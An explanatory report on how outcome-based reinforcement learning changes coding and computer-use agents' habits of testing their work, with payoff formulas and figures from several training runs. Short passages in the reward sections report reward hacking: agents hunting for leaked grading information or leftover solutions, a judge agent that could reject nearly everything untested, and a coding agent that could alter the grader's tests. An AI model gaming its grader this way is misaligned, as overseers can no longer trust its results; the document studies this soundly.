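# How outcome-based reinforcement learning shapes agents' habits of checking their work

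## What counts as checking, and what does outcome reward measure?

Here, an AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, taking an action, reading the result, and then taking the next action. A coding agent runs commands and edits files, while a computer-use agent reads screenshots and clicks and types on a graphical screen. Developers often train both by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and an algorithm makes the actions from the better-scoring attempts more probable. Often the model receives a single score at the end, called an outcome reward, that depends only on whether the finished task passed.

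Agents check whether their work is right as they go, by running tests, reopening files they have edited, and looking at the screen after a click. An outcome reward doesn't directly credit these checks, yet training with one has made some agents check more and others check less. To see how that can happen, it helps to distinguish the agent's checks from the training system's scoring, which can also look like testing but is done to decide the score.

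### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies its tools, prompts and feedback. When the harness queries the model, the model either requests a tool call, such as a shell command, or writes a message to the user. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the text the model has already seen, and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model writes a message and requests no further tool, which may take hundreds of calls.

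Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to its coding agent, describes a loop with three phases that blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. The model chooses each step based on the last one, so the basic loop doesn't require it to verify its work. It can write its final message right after an edit.

*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a short coding example from a training run at Xiaomi. The agent had to write code that filters out hidden files, with a flag to control the filtering. It read the code that calls the filter, drafted the filter, and added it to the file with an edit command. As its last step before submitting, it ran the code on a file named .secret.csv with both settings of the flag, and the output matched what it expected.

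The pattern is similar when an agent works on a screen. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, documentation for developers who let Claude models operate a desktop, gives an example in which a user asks for a picture of a cat. The model clicks to open a web browser and requests a screenshot. After receiving it, the model clicks again, types "pictures of cats", and requests another screenshot. The harness may answer the click and the typing with just "OK", which confirms that the action went through, but only the screenshot shows what the action did.

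### Five things that go by the name of checking

The most familiar kind of checking is running existing tests. Software projects usually come with a test suite, and an agent asked to fix failing tests will typically run the suite, read the errors, edit the code and run the suite again. These tests are useful because somebody else wrote down the right answers, but an old suite may not cover a feature the agent has just added. Ye and colleagues delete the original tests for whatever functionality the agent must rebuild, so an agent in their tasks cannot rely on them.

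That leaves writing new tests and running them, as the agent did with .secret.csv. A new test can target exactly the behaviour the user asked for, but its expected answer comes from the same model that wrote the code. If the model misread the instruction, the code and the test can share the mistake, and the test passes. This is a false pass, meaning a check that passes even though the work is wrong.

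A check that takes less effort is to reopen the edited file, or list the changes with the version-control program Git, and confirm that the edit landed where it should. This catches a botched edit or a change to the wrong file, but it does not run the code. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, sorted the actions in 143,209 recorded attempts at programming tasks and kept this kind of inspection separate from testing. How often an agent inspects its changes can depend on its reasoning-effort setting as well as its training. When they ran Claude Opus 4.8 in one harness and changed only that setting, the share of attempts in which the agent inspected its changes after the last edit rose from 12.7% at the lowest setting to 66.8% at the highest.

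In a screen check, a computer-use agent compares the screen after an action with what the action was meant to do. Receiving a screenshot doesn't count as a check. In the loop described in OpenAI's *Computer use*, the harness sends a fresh screenshot after every batch of actions, whether or not the model uses it. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking the result, and suggests a prompt that has the model state in one sentence what the screenshot shows and whether the step worked. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods for agents that use graphical interfaces, points out that much of a computer's state, including files, databases and application memory, may never appear on the screen. A screen check can therefore miss a failure, such as when a dialogue box closes normally but the file behind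 it has not changed.

The last item is the agent's closing statement that the work is done, which ends the loop and returns control to the user. Bolin's example is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The model can make this claim with or without evidence, though people easily take it as a sign that the agent has checked. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a check only when the agent actively obtains outside evidence, for instance by running the program or inspecting a file, so a declaration of completion does not qualify. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots by writing code, similarly records a claim of success when the agent calls a function named "done", and a hidden program then decides whether the task succeeded.

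"Check" therefore means an action the agent itself takes to learn whether its work is right, such as the tests, the rereading and the screen comparison. The closing statement is a report, which may or may not be based on checks.

Researchers who agree on this much still count checking differently, which matters when comparing their figures. Badertdinov and Golubev mark an attempt as unverified if no recognised test framework reports a pass after the last change to the project's code. Ye and colleagues count the distinct verification commands after the final edit, including throwaway scripts and plain runs of the program. The .secret.csv test counts under Ye and colleagues' rule, but under Badertdinov and Golubev's the attempt would be unverified unless the agent had run the test through a framework such as pytest. Luo and colleagues instead have three language models read the record of each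 attempt, find the point at which a complete solution (the "candidate") first exists, and judge whether any checking follows.

### What the reward measures

*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a training system from Huawei, describes the standard set-up. A task consists of a problem statement, a software repository and a grader, which is a program that tests whether the problem has been solved. The policy, meaning the model under training, works on the task through the harness until it stops, and this complete attempt is called a rollout. The grader then runs on the repository as the agent left it and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.

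That single digit can cover hundreds of steps. Ye and colleagues allow a rollout up to 500 turns and about 516,000 tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Hu and colleagues say that agents on graphical interfaces typically take 50 to 200 steps, with a reward of 1 on completion and 0 at every step before it.

The agent usually cannot see the grader. Ye and colleagues keep the grader's tests outside the agent's environment until its work is over, because otherwise the agent could write code that satisfies only those tests. Information can still leak. Du and colleagues saw agents find shortcuts to grading information, so they restricted network access and hid the repository's history during the attempt. Ye and colleagues had an agent search caches and compiled files for remnants of the solution, and dropped the tasks where such remnants let it bypass the work. Getting the reward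 without doing the task it was meant to stand for is called reward hacking.

A hidden grader can also be wrong. When Ye and colleagues built their tasks, they had a reviewing agent compare the grader's verdicts with its own reading of each solution, and they rejected tasks whose tests passed bad work or failed good work. Unlike the checks an agent runs on its own work, the grader's verdict sets the reward.

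To turn rewards into learning, many of these projects use GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The policy attempts the same task several times, and each rollout receives an "advantage", a number that compares it with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward of this rollout − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Some teams, including Ye and colleagues, who run 32 rollouts per task, don't divide by the standard deviation. If 8 of the 32 pass, the group mean is 0.25, so each passing rollout has an advantage of 0.75 and each failing one −0.25. Dividing would stretch these to about 1.73 and −0.58. Training then makes what the policy wrote in the passing rollouts more probable and what it wrote in the failing ones less probable. The advantage applies to the whole rollout, so a command that ran a crucial test gets the same weight as one in the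 same rollout that needlessly listed a directory. When all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, however many of the rollouts were wrong (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, 2026).

### Where the agent's checks drop out

In the set-up that Du and colleagues describe, the reward depends only on the final state of the repository, not on the agent's own checks. If the agent in the hidden-file filter example had submitted straight after the edit, without trying .secret.csv, the grader would have run the same hidden tests on the same code and given the same reward. An agent that runs twenty tests of its own but still submits a wrong solution earns 0.

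A check can still affect the reward, but only through what the agent does next. Luo and colleagues give a record of an agent that had to finish and compile a proof in Coq, a language in which a computer can verify mathematical arguments. The agent wrote a complete proof and ran the compiler, which rejected one step. The agent rewrote that step, compiled again without error, and stopped. Luo and colleagues then rebuilt the state before the repair and ran the official grader on it. The first complete proof scored 0 and the final one scored 1. The compiler's message prompted the repair that raised the score.

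This example gives the agent slightly too much credit for checking. The task required the compiled file as well as the proof, so the agent had to run the compiler anyway. When a task requires something that only a check would produce, outcome reward does reinforce that check. Most tasks ask for working code and let the agent decide whether to test it.

Agents can therefore reach the same score in quite different ways. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. Every pair differed reliably on at least two of six measures of working style, such as the number of actions and the number of test runs. When they split a single agent's repeated attempts into halves, the halves differed that much by chance in only 6.4% of splits. Badertdinov and Golubev acknowledge that paired agents may have solved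 different tasks, since the pairs were matched on total score. A pair could also differ on two measures without differing in testing. Still, a success rate alone is little evidence of how much an agent checked. Some researchers respond by adding a process reward for intermediate steps to the reward for the result.

### Two expectations

From the same fact, that the reward contains no term for checking, people draw opposite predictions about what training will do.

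On the first view, outcome reward should teach agents to check their work. A check that exposes an error gives the agent a chance to fix it before the grader runs. Rollouts that contain useful checks should then pass more often than other attempts at the same task, score above the group mean, and have their actions reinforced, including the checks. Checks that lead to repairs would become more common without anyone specifying which checks to run. Ye and colleagues report a training run that fits this view. With a 0-or-1 reward and no bonus for testing, their agent came to run a wider variety of checks after its last edit.

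On the second view, the same reward should teach agents to skip checks, and sometimes to cheat. Checks use up turns and tokens, and an agent that runs out of either may never finish. If the candidate is already right, stopping there earns the same reward of 1 as going on to test it. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a policy ran fewer tests later in training, although it had a testing tool and the harness reminded it to use it. An agent may also be able to earn the reward without gathering any evidence. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes an agent that judges whether submitted programs are correct. Because 85% of the programs in the agent's training data were incorrect, a policy rewarded only for the right verdict could do well by rejecting nearly everything and testing nothing. A coding agent that can reach the grader's tests could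 cheat by changing them.

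## How can a reward given only at the end change how often an agent checks?

GRPO makes an agent run tests more often if rollouts that include a test tend to pass more often than other attempts at the same task, and less often if they tend to pass less often. Testing can therefore increase in one training run and decrease in another, or do both at different times in the same run.

### One group of eight rollouts

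Suppose a policy attempts a task eight times. In four rollouts it tests its code before submitting, and three of those pass the grader. In the other four it submits untested code, and one passes. The group's mean reward and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of +1 and each failing one gets −1. The four tested rollouts have a net advantage of 3 − 1 = +2, and the four untested ones have 1 − 3 = −2. The trainer in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* also compares eight rollouts per task but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the totals would be +1 and −1.

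These totals determine how the update changes the decision to test. Suppose the policy makes that decision once per rollout, always at the same point, and tests with probability c. Each rollout that tested moves the log-odds of testing by (1 − c) times its advantage, and each rollout that didn't moves them by −c times its advantage. Adding up all eight gives 2(1 − c) + 2c = 2, whatever c was. For any group, the total push towards testing is

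push = (tested × untested ÷ group size) × (pass rate with a test − pass rate without) ÷ standard deviation

where "tested" and "untested" are the numbers of rollouts of each kind. No term in the formula depends on whether the test found anything. If rollouts that get stuck on a build error never reach the testing stage, then passing rollouts will contain more tests even if no test ever led to a fix, and the update will reinforce testing anyway. The opposite happens if the agent tests most when it is already in trouble.

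If all eight rollouts include a test, the update does not change how likely the agent is to test, because there is no rollout without a test to compare against. Luo and colleagues found that ten agents working in a terminal checked their first complete candidate in 99.5% of attempts, so for agents like these the reward can change which checks they run more than whether they check at all.

The push is also zero in any group whose rollouts all earn the same reward, however much their testing differed, and such groups are common. In the plain GRPO run in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, every rollout failed in 50.9% of the 2,116 groups and every rollout passed in 7.8%. The policy could learn only from the remaining 41.4%. *ScienceIDE* (2026), which trains agents on scientific codebases, also reports that most groups score nearly all 0 or nearly all 1. Du and colleagues saw the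 share of uninformative groups rise from 44.7% to 51.4% over one run, as the policy learned to pass all eight attempts at more of the tasks. A policy that passes a task 95% of the time will pass all eight attempts in about two-thirds of its groups, so training does little to make it test more or less on tasks it has mastered.

Some trainers compare rollouts of different tasks instead. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a training method from NVIDIA, runs each task once and subtracts the mean reward of the whole batch. Even a task that the policy always passes then changes the policy, because everything the policy did in that task, including any tests it ran, gets a positive advantage.

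Even in a mixed group, the comparison is noisy. With four rollouts on each side, chance alone typically shifts the difference in pass rates by about 33 percentage points, so a single group can easily push the policy the wrong way. A modest benefit from testing shows up only across many groups.

### When a check pays for itself

How large that benefit is depends on the agent and the task. The following model is only an illustration. An agent has a candidate and can either submit it or run one check first and act on the result. The check changes its chance of passing by

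gain = (1 − p) × d × r − p × f × b − k

Here p is the chance that the candidate is already right. If it is wrong, the check detects the error with probability d, and the agent then repairs it with probability r. If it is right, the check raises a false alarm with probability f, and the agent then breaks the correct candidate with probability b. The last term, k, is the chance that checking uses up the agent's turns or tokens and makes it fail the task.

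Measurements by Luo and colleagues give d = 0.61, r = 0.49 and f = 0.10. The values b = 0.2 and k = 0.02 are guesses. At p = 0.3, the check rescues 0.7 × 0.61 × 0.49, or about 21%, of all attempts. False alarms and the budget take away less than 3 percentage points, so the gain is about +0.18. At p = 0.9, there are few errors to find and the gain is about −0.01. The gain is zero near p = 0.87.

The agents in Luo and colleagues' study were far below that. On TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, their first candidates were right 12% to 49% of the time. Their pass rate rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first candidate and the final result, compared with about 18 points in the model for the same average p. The model probably underestimates the gain because it allows only one check, whereas a real agent can keep checking and may fix errors that its first check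 missed.

A stronger agent may gain more from checking than a weaker one, even though it has fewer errors to fix. GPT-5.5's first candidate was right about four times as often as that of Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model. But GPT-5.5 repaired three-quarters of the errors it detected, while Qwen3.5-9B repaired less than a quarter. With each model's own rates in the formula and the same guesses for b and k, the estimated gain is +0.16 for GPT-5.5 and +0.12 for Qwen3.5-9B. If r falls close to zero, checking is no longer worthwhile however many errors there are, because the agent can rarely fix the errors it finds.

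The same arithmetic gives an estimate of when an agent should stop checking. Starting from p = 0.3, one check that finds nothing raises the chance that the candidate is right to about 0.5. If each later check is as likely as the first to catch a remaining error, a second check adds another 0.12 to the expected reward, a third adds 0.06, a fourth adds 0.01, and a fifth subtracts 0.02. A check that repeats an earlier one can't find anything new, so it only lowers the expected reward.

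If half of a group of eight run a check, these gains give an expected push on the policy towards checking of about +0.75 at p = 0.3 and −0.05 at p = 0.9. In this model, outcome reward strongly favours checking when candidates are often wrong and only weakly discourages it when they are mostly right. If an agent's testing falls steeply during training, the small loss of reward from needless checks is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Probably either k is much larger than 0.02 or something outside the model is contributing.

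### Credit for everything in the rollout

The model leaves out the fact that GRPO credits each rollout as a whole. *TRACE* (2026) points out that an outcome reward therefore can't separate the useful tool calls in a rollout from the redundant or harmful ones.

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, studied this effect in a model that solves problems in text, without tools. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers in the correct format. To find where the model could have stopped, they identified the first sentence of each solution at which a program could extract the right answer, then counted checking-related words before and after that point. As accuracy rose during training, these words became more frequent both before and after that point. On the same problem, passing rollouts also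 repeated their final answer more often than failing ones. Redundant checking received positive credit because it went along with success.

To try to break the link, Wei and colleagues then cut passing rollouts short soon after the right answer, added the shortened versions to the group, and ranked them above the originals. Three models trained this way used 22% to 28% fewer thinking tokens than before. Their average accuracy stayed within a point of where it started, which suggests that much of the later checking was unnecessary.

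There are two reasons to interpret this cautiously. The model has no confirmation that its answer is right when it first writes it down, so checking it may be sensible even if the check changes nothing. Also, when Wei and colleagues applied ordinary GRPO to the same three models, which had already learned to reason at length, the models' thinking got slightly shorter, to between 91% and 98% of its original length. The growth in redundant checking may therefore occur mainly in models that are learning to reason from scratch.

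When a rollout fails, shared credit penalizes even its good checks. Suppose that in the same group of eight, the one failing rollout with tests ran seven of them, while the three passing ones ran one each. The rollouts with tests still pass more often, but the test commands now have a total credit of 3 × (+1) + 7 × (−1) = −4.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) analyses models that call tools while they reason, trained with a version of GRPO that averages rewards over turns. It shows that the total credit on tool calls is negative exactly when failing rollouts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than passing ones. This can happen even if most rollouts pass, and it is likely because models tend to retry failed tool calls, and the retries are concentrated in rollouts that fail. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on maths problems with a code tool, the total was negative in most batches.

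Averaging the loss over all the tokens in a batch, as many trainers do, can make this worse, because long rollouts then count for more and failing rollouts are often long. In the GRPO run in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, failing rollouts averaged about 35,000 tokens and passing ones 24,600. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* reports that weighting by length turned the total credit on tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches.

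The effect of negative credit on behaviour is less clear. In the Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct run, the model's tool calls failed more often as training went on, and its accuracy fell below that of a model without tools, but it kept calling the tool about as often. By contrast, Hu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stopped calling its Python tool within about 200 steps under GRPO. Under their own method, which gives every rollout the same weight regardless of length, it still made 3.25 calls per rollout. The two methods also differed in other ways, and a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, kept using the tool under GRPO.

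These mixed results may arise partly because penalising an action makes it rarer only if the alternatives are penalised less. If everything the policy tried after an error ended in failure, training penalises the alternatives along with the retry, so retries may not become rarer. These experiments are also indirect evidence about checking, since the models mostly used the tool to work out answers rather than to test finished work.

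### Fast rollouts reach the trainer first

Running tests takes time, which can affect what the policy learns even though the reward doesn't depend on time. Many trainers are asynchronous, meaning workers generate rollouts continuously while a learner updates the policy on whichever rollouts have finished.

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained an agent to write programs that fit statistical models to data. Some of these programs run far longer than others. On one text-classification task, the average running time of the agent's programs collapsed during training. The agent settled on a simple method, logistic regression, that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although a slower method scored 0.65. Yang and colleagues explain this by counting how many samples of an action the trainer collects in a period T:

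samples ≈ (probability that the policy chooses the action) × T ÷ (time the action takes)

Suppose a policy is equally likely to submit straight away, which takes 2 minutes, or to run a full test suite first, which takes 10. By this formula, an hour yields 15 untested rollouts and 3 tested ones, so the untested ones supply five times as many updates.

Over many hours, finished rollouts arrive in roughly the proportions in which the policy chooses them, because a worker that starts a slow rollout is busy for longer but chooses again when it finishes. Until the slow rollouts finish, though, the sample is biased toward fast ones. If 100 workers start together and half of them run the test suite, the 50 untested rollouts may all finish before any tested ones, for example after 2 minutes. A trainer that needs 50 rollouts for an update will then use only untested work. By the time the tested rollouts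 arrive, they come from an out-of-date policy, and the trainer may not use them. Hu, Zhang and colleagues, for instance, discard a rollout if the policy has moved too far since generating it.

Time limits also remove slow rollouts. Du and colleagues excluded 7.1% of the rollouts in their run with Claude Code, mostly because they timed out. Exclusion doesn't penalise the agent for testing, but it also gives the agent no credit for tests that worked.

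The bias towards fast rollouts should discourage testing mainly where untested work usually passes, because untested rollouts that score below average bring more penalties the faster they arrive. Most tests also aren't slow. When Du and colleagues timed the grader in a run with another harness, the median grading took about 4 seconds, though the slowest 1% took more than 15 minutes. An agent running similar tests would presumably wait about as long, which would limit the problem to a small share of tasks.

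To correct the bias, Yang and colleagues multiply each update by the time the action took. This improved their agent's best solutions by 3.85% on average. Running times still fell during training, which they attribute to good programs generally being fast. A trainer that waits for every rollout of a task before updating avoids the bias among those rollouts, but its workers may sit idle until the slowest rollout finishes.

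### Turn and token limits

Trainers also cap rollout length, and the cap determines k in the payoff model. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* limits rollouts to 60 turns and 65,536 tokens in training, and to 150 turns and twice as many tokens at evaluation. Rollouts in the GRPO run averaged 52 turns, so a typical agent had little room left to test its work, repair it and test again.

In the model, raising k from 0.02 to 0.1 lowers the break-even point from 0.87 to 0.62, and raising k to 0.2 lowers it to 0.31. Under a tight limit, an agent could learn to skip checks that it would have plenty of time for after training.

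The value of k depends on how the trainer treats a rollout that hits the limit. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, the agent has to issue a command to submit its work, so a rollout that runs out of turns while testing a correct fix submits nothing. Du and colleagues grade the repository as the agent left it and keep that result even if the rollout reached the turn or token limit. A correct fix followed by too much testing can still pass, which makes k close to zero.

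Other trainers leave these rollouts out of the update but keep their rewards in the group's average. *ScienceIDE* does this with a limit of 50 turns, and so does *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains agents to do research on the web. In the group of eight, suppose the failing rollout with a test failed because it ran out of turns. Its advantage of −1 is left out of the update, so the rollouts with a test have a net advantage of +3 instead of +2, and the agent isn't penalised for checking at length. *Vision-DeepResearch* (2026), which trains an agent to search the web using text and images, warns that without such protection a few very long rollouts can suppress correct steps and destabilise training.

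### Predictions

Outcome reward should make an agent check its work more when its first attempts are often wrong, its checks reveal the errors, and it can fix a fair share of them. The agent must also pass the tasks only some of the time, and check more in some rollouts than in others. The increase should be larger if the turn limit leaves room for a fix, or if the trainer grades unfinished work as it stands. Checks that catch errors other checks miss should become more common first. Redundant checks may spread with them because they get credit for the same successes.

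Checking will probably decline when most candidate solutions are already right, or when the agent finds errors that it can't fix. If the harm from needless checks is the only cause, the decline should be slow. A steep decline is more likely when tests are concentrated in failing rollouts, when long rollouts count more in the loss, or when checking often pushes the agent past its turn limit. Slow test suites should add to the decline if the trainer is asynchronous and discards late rollouts.

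Over a single long run, checking could rise early on, then level off or fall as the agent's first attempts improve. If the payoff model correctly explains the fall, checking should drop mainly on tasks the agent has learned to solve. If it drops just as much on tasks the agent still gets wrong, then the turn limits, the speed of the tests or the credit on failing rollouts are more likely causes.

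## In which training runs did coding agents learn to check more?

Three teams, two at Xiaomi and one at Huawei, counted a coding agent's checks and found more late in training than early, or more after training than before. The teams counted different things, and in all three cases the agents also changed in other ways that affect the counts. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* found that checks decreased.

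### What the three teams counted

Ye and colleagues trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 with GRPO on 5,545 tasks drawn from 3,185 open-source codebases in 23 programming languages. For each task, an agent chose a working feature in a codebase, deleted its core code and wrote a description of what the feature should do. The model then had to rebuild the feature. Each of its 32 rollouts received a reward of 1 or 0 based on hidden tests, with no bonus for the model's own testing. Over the run, the pass rate on 200 held-out tasks rose from 35.0% to 44.7%.

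The number of distinct checking commands after the last edit rose by about a quarter, from 2.03 to 2.53 per rollout. A repeated command counts once, so this measures variety more than frequency. The count also excludes every check that led to a repair, because the repair is a later edit. The figure describes the agent's final round of checks before it submits, and is weak evidence about testing earlier in the task.

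Ye and colleagues made the same count on three outside benchmarks, comparing the first three checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) with the last three. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the count rose from 2.01 to 2.61, slightly more than in training. On SWE-bench Pro, which asks for fixes to real repositories, it rose from 0.80 to 0.96. On ProgramBench, where the agent builds whole programs, it rose only from 0.93 to 0.99. The set of rollouts they could measure varied between checkpoints, so the ProgramBench change may not reflect a real difference.

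Du and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 2,699 repository tasks, also with a 0-or-1 reward from hidden tests. They used GSPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps the group comparison but limits each update at the level of whole rollouts instead of single tokens. Between the first 420 and the last 420 rollouts of the run that used the OpenHands harness, the share in which the agent reopened a file it had edited rose from 73.6% to 98.1%. The share in which it ran the test suite rose from 85.0% to 93.6%, and the share in which it reproduced the failure before editing anything rose from 6.7% to 11.2%.

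A program found these behaviours by applying fixed rules to each transcript, so the figures don't depend on a language model's judgement. Each figure is the share of rollouts that showed the behaviour, so a rollout with one test run counts the same as one with twenty. The samples are small. At eight rollouts per task, 420 rollouts could come from as few as 53 tasks, and the early and late tasks may differ. The number of rollouts that reproduced failures rose from 28 at the start to 47 at the end. The rise in rereading, from 309 rollouts to 412, is much harder to attribute to chance. Du and colleagues ran each configuration only once, although they also saw test runs become more frequent in a separate run with Claude Code as the harness.

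The third count covers checks made during the work. In *When Requirements Interact*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained MiMo-V2.5 and a newer model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash-SFT, on 4,670 tasks in which a fix for one requirement can break another. One task might ask for input validation, the ability to undo a failed change, and compatibility with older code that reads the same data. The team counted edit–test loops, in which one or more edits are followed by test output in a later turn.

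On a benchmark of 100 such tasks, MiMo-V2.5 averaged 3.48 loops per rollout before training and 4.34 after it. The newer model's average rose more, from 2.96 to 4.90. The share of rollouts with at least two loops rose by about nine percentage points for each model, to 72.7% for MiMo-V2.5 and 78.3% for the newer one. Cai and colleagues ran each model on the same tasks before and after training, so a change in the mix of tasks can't explain the rise. Their measure is also closer to the checks rewarded in the previous section's payoff model, because it includes checks that led to another edit.

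### Longer rollouts

Trained agents often worked for longer, and a longer rollout has more room for checks. In Du and colleagues' OpenHands run, the average rollout grew from 46.6 turns to 83.1. A rough calculation gives an idea of how much this matters. If the agent does something at a constant rate per turn, the share of rollouts in which it does it at least once is

share = 1 − e^(−rate × turns)

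The initial 73.6% for rereading an edited file implies about 2.9 rereads per 100 turns. At 83.1 turns, the same rate gives 91%, so length alone would account for about 17 of the 24.5 points by which rereading rose. For running the test suite, the formula gives 97%, more than the 93.6% that Du and colleagues observed.

The calculation treats every rollout as having the average length, and agents don't test at random moments. Rollouts may also have become longer partly because the agent was checking more, in which case length isn't a separate explanation. Still, these figures don't show that the agent became more inclined to run tests at any given turn.

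The mix of tool calls supports the same conclusion. At the start of the run, 20.1% of the agent's calls inspected files through shell commands and 14.5% used the harness's file-viewing command. By the end, the shares were 9.7% and 24.6%. Together they stayed at about 34% of calls, so the agent inspected more files mainly because it made more calls. The switch between commands could also have affected the count of rereading. If the scan recognises the viewing command more reliably than a shell command that prints part of a file, the measured share would rise even if the agent reread its files just as often.

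Rollout length explains less of what Ye and colleagues found. On SWE-bench Pro, rollouts grew by 34% and distinct final checks by only 20%. On Terminal-Bench, checks grew by 30% and turns by 17%. On ProgramBench, rollouts became 21% shorter, from 155.1 turns to 122.8, and the number of final checks held steady. On these last two benchmarks, the agent therefore ran more distinct final checks per turn than before.

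In Cai and colleagues' runs, the amount of code also grew. MiMo-V2.5 changed an average of 451 lines per rollout before training and 3,632 after it, which works out to 130 lines per edit–test loop before and about 840 after. Because these are averages, a few rollouts that rewrote very large files could account for much of the increase. For the newer model, lines per loop rose only from 118 to 136. MiMo-V2.5 therefore tested more often per task after training, but it changed far more code for each round of testing.

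Longer rollouts also have a drawback. On the 500 validation tasks that Du and colleagues used throughout the OpenHands run, the share of attempts in which the agent used up its budget repeating itself without progress rose from 1.6% to 5.4%. Over the same period, the share of tasks solved rose from 63.8% to 68.6%, so the extra work was worthwhile overall.

### Did the extra checks raise the pass rate?

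The most direct evidence comes from Ye and colleagues. On their held-out tasks, rollouts in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often than rollouts without such checks (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.6). They compared only rollouts of the same task by the same checkpoint, which rules out the possibility that the difference arose because agents write more checks on easy tasks or because later checkpoints are better at both checking and coding. They also compared rollouts by how much the agent read before its first edit and by how much of its code it drafted in its reasoning. Those differences were 0.7 and 1.95 points, and both confidence intervals included zero.

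The 4.2-point gap is still an association, because the agent decided when to write a check. Rollouts that get stuck on a build error may never reach the testing stage, so the gap could exist even if the tests found nothing. If the agent writes more tests when something looks wrong, the gap understates the benefit of testing.

Rollouts in the comparison group, which had no agent-written checks, may still have included a build or a run of the project's remaining tests. The 4.2 points therefore don't estimate what would happen if the agent stopped checking altogether. Luo and colleagues' comparison between an agent's first candidate and its final result, described earlier, is more informative about that, and the average gain there was 25 points. To measure the effect of agent-written checks alone, a team could copy a rollout when the candidate is complete, let some copies write tests, prevent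 the others from doing so, and grade them all.

GRPO would reinforce checking even if checking doesn't cause the higher pass rate, but a gap of 4.2 points is a weak signal. If half of a group of 32 rollouts write a check, the pass rate is around 40%, and the true gap is 4.2 points, chance typically shifts the measured gap by about 17 points. Averaging over 32 such tasks reduces this noise to about 3 points, and the update would then favour checking roughly nine times in ten. A gap this small can therefore make agent-written checks more common over a long run, but a short run might show no change.

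Du and colleagues' results fit the idea that checking helped, but they don't isolate its effect. Between the first and last third of the OpenHands run, the share of tasks the agent solved in all eight attempts rose from 28.3% to 39.4%, while the share it solved at least once rose only from 83.2% to 87.9%. An agent that catches its own mistakes should succeed more consistently on tasks it can already solve. But the agent also examined twice as many files before its first edit, and the share of its tool calls with formatting errors fell from 1.07% to 0.15%. Either change could also have made it more consistent.

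The agent's ability to recover from failed commands changed little. Among rollouts in which a command failed, the share that went on to solve the task rose only from 63.9% to 66.8%. In the payoff model, a check has little value unless the agent can repair what it finds. A failed command is only a rough proxy for an error exposed by a check, but these figures don't suggest that repair improved as much as rereading did.

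### Filtering the tasks

The choice of tasks may matter as much as the reward. Ye et al. and Du et al. both screened their tasks to avoid uninformative groups, in which all rollouts pass or all fail.

Ye and colleagues first tested each task in six fresh copies of its environment. The hidden tests had to fail in the two copies where the feature was missing and pass in all four where the original code had been restored. They then removed tasks with leaked solutions or faulty tests. Finally, they had a strong model attempt each remaining task several times and kept only the tasks that it sometimes passed and sometimes failed.

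Du and colleagues narrowed 36,884 candidate tasks to 2,699. In the last step, they kept only tasks that another model had solved one, two or three times in four attempts. In the pool before that step, the model never solved 72.7% of the tasks and always solved 13.4%. When they trained on a random sample of that pool, the policy's score on their validation tasks didn't improve.

To test whether screening was worth the loss of tasks, Ye and colleagues trained the same model on about 8,000 tasks that they had neither cleaned nor filtered. This version scored lower on all three evaluations they compared than the version trained on all 5,545 filtered tasks, by 0.59 points on SWE-bench Pro, 4.49 points on the held-out tasks, and 4.59 points on DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark of 113 long coding tasks. On the held-out tasks, training on a random subset of just 1,000 filtered tasks gave a pass rate of 41.3%,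 compared with about 40.2% for the 8,000 unfiltered tasks. A random subset of 3,000 filtered tasks gave 43.2%, and the full filtered set gave 44.7%.

Faulty graders could also weaken the incentive to check. Cai and colleagues' automated reviews of 3,067 candidate tasks found that the tests for 60% accepted at least one wrong solution. If a grader passes a half-finished feature, an agent that notices the missing half and adds it earns no more reward than one that stops early. The tests for 23% of the tasks rejected correct solutions, which makes the reward for careful work less reliable. It is unknown whether these faults change how much agents check. Ye and colleagues didn't count checks in the 8,000-task run, so their comparison shows only that filtering helped the agent solve more tasks.

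### Testing habits that developers describe without counts

Some developers have reported, without giving figures, that their agents picked up testing during reinforcement learning. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) presents DeepSWE-Preview, a coding agent that the company and a group called Agentica trained from the open model Qwen3-32B. The agent is unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark, which appeared a year later. It was trained only with reinforcement learning, on about 4,500 tasks from real repositories, and received a reward of 1 if its code passed a selection of tests and 0 otherwise. In 200 training steps, its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42%.

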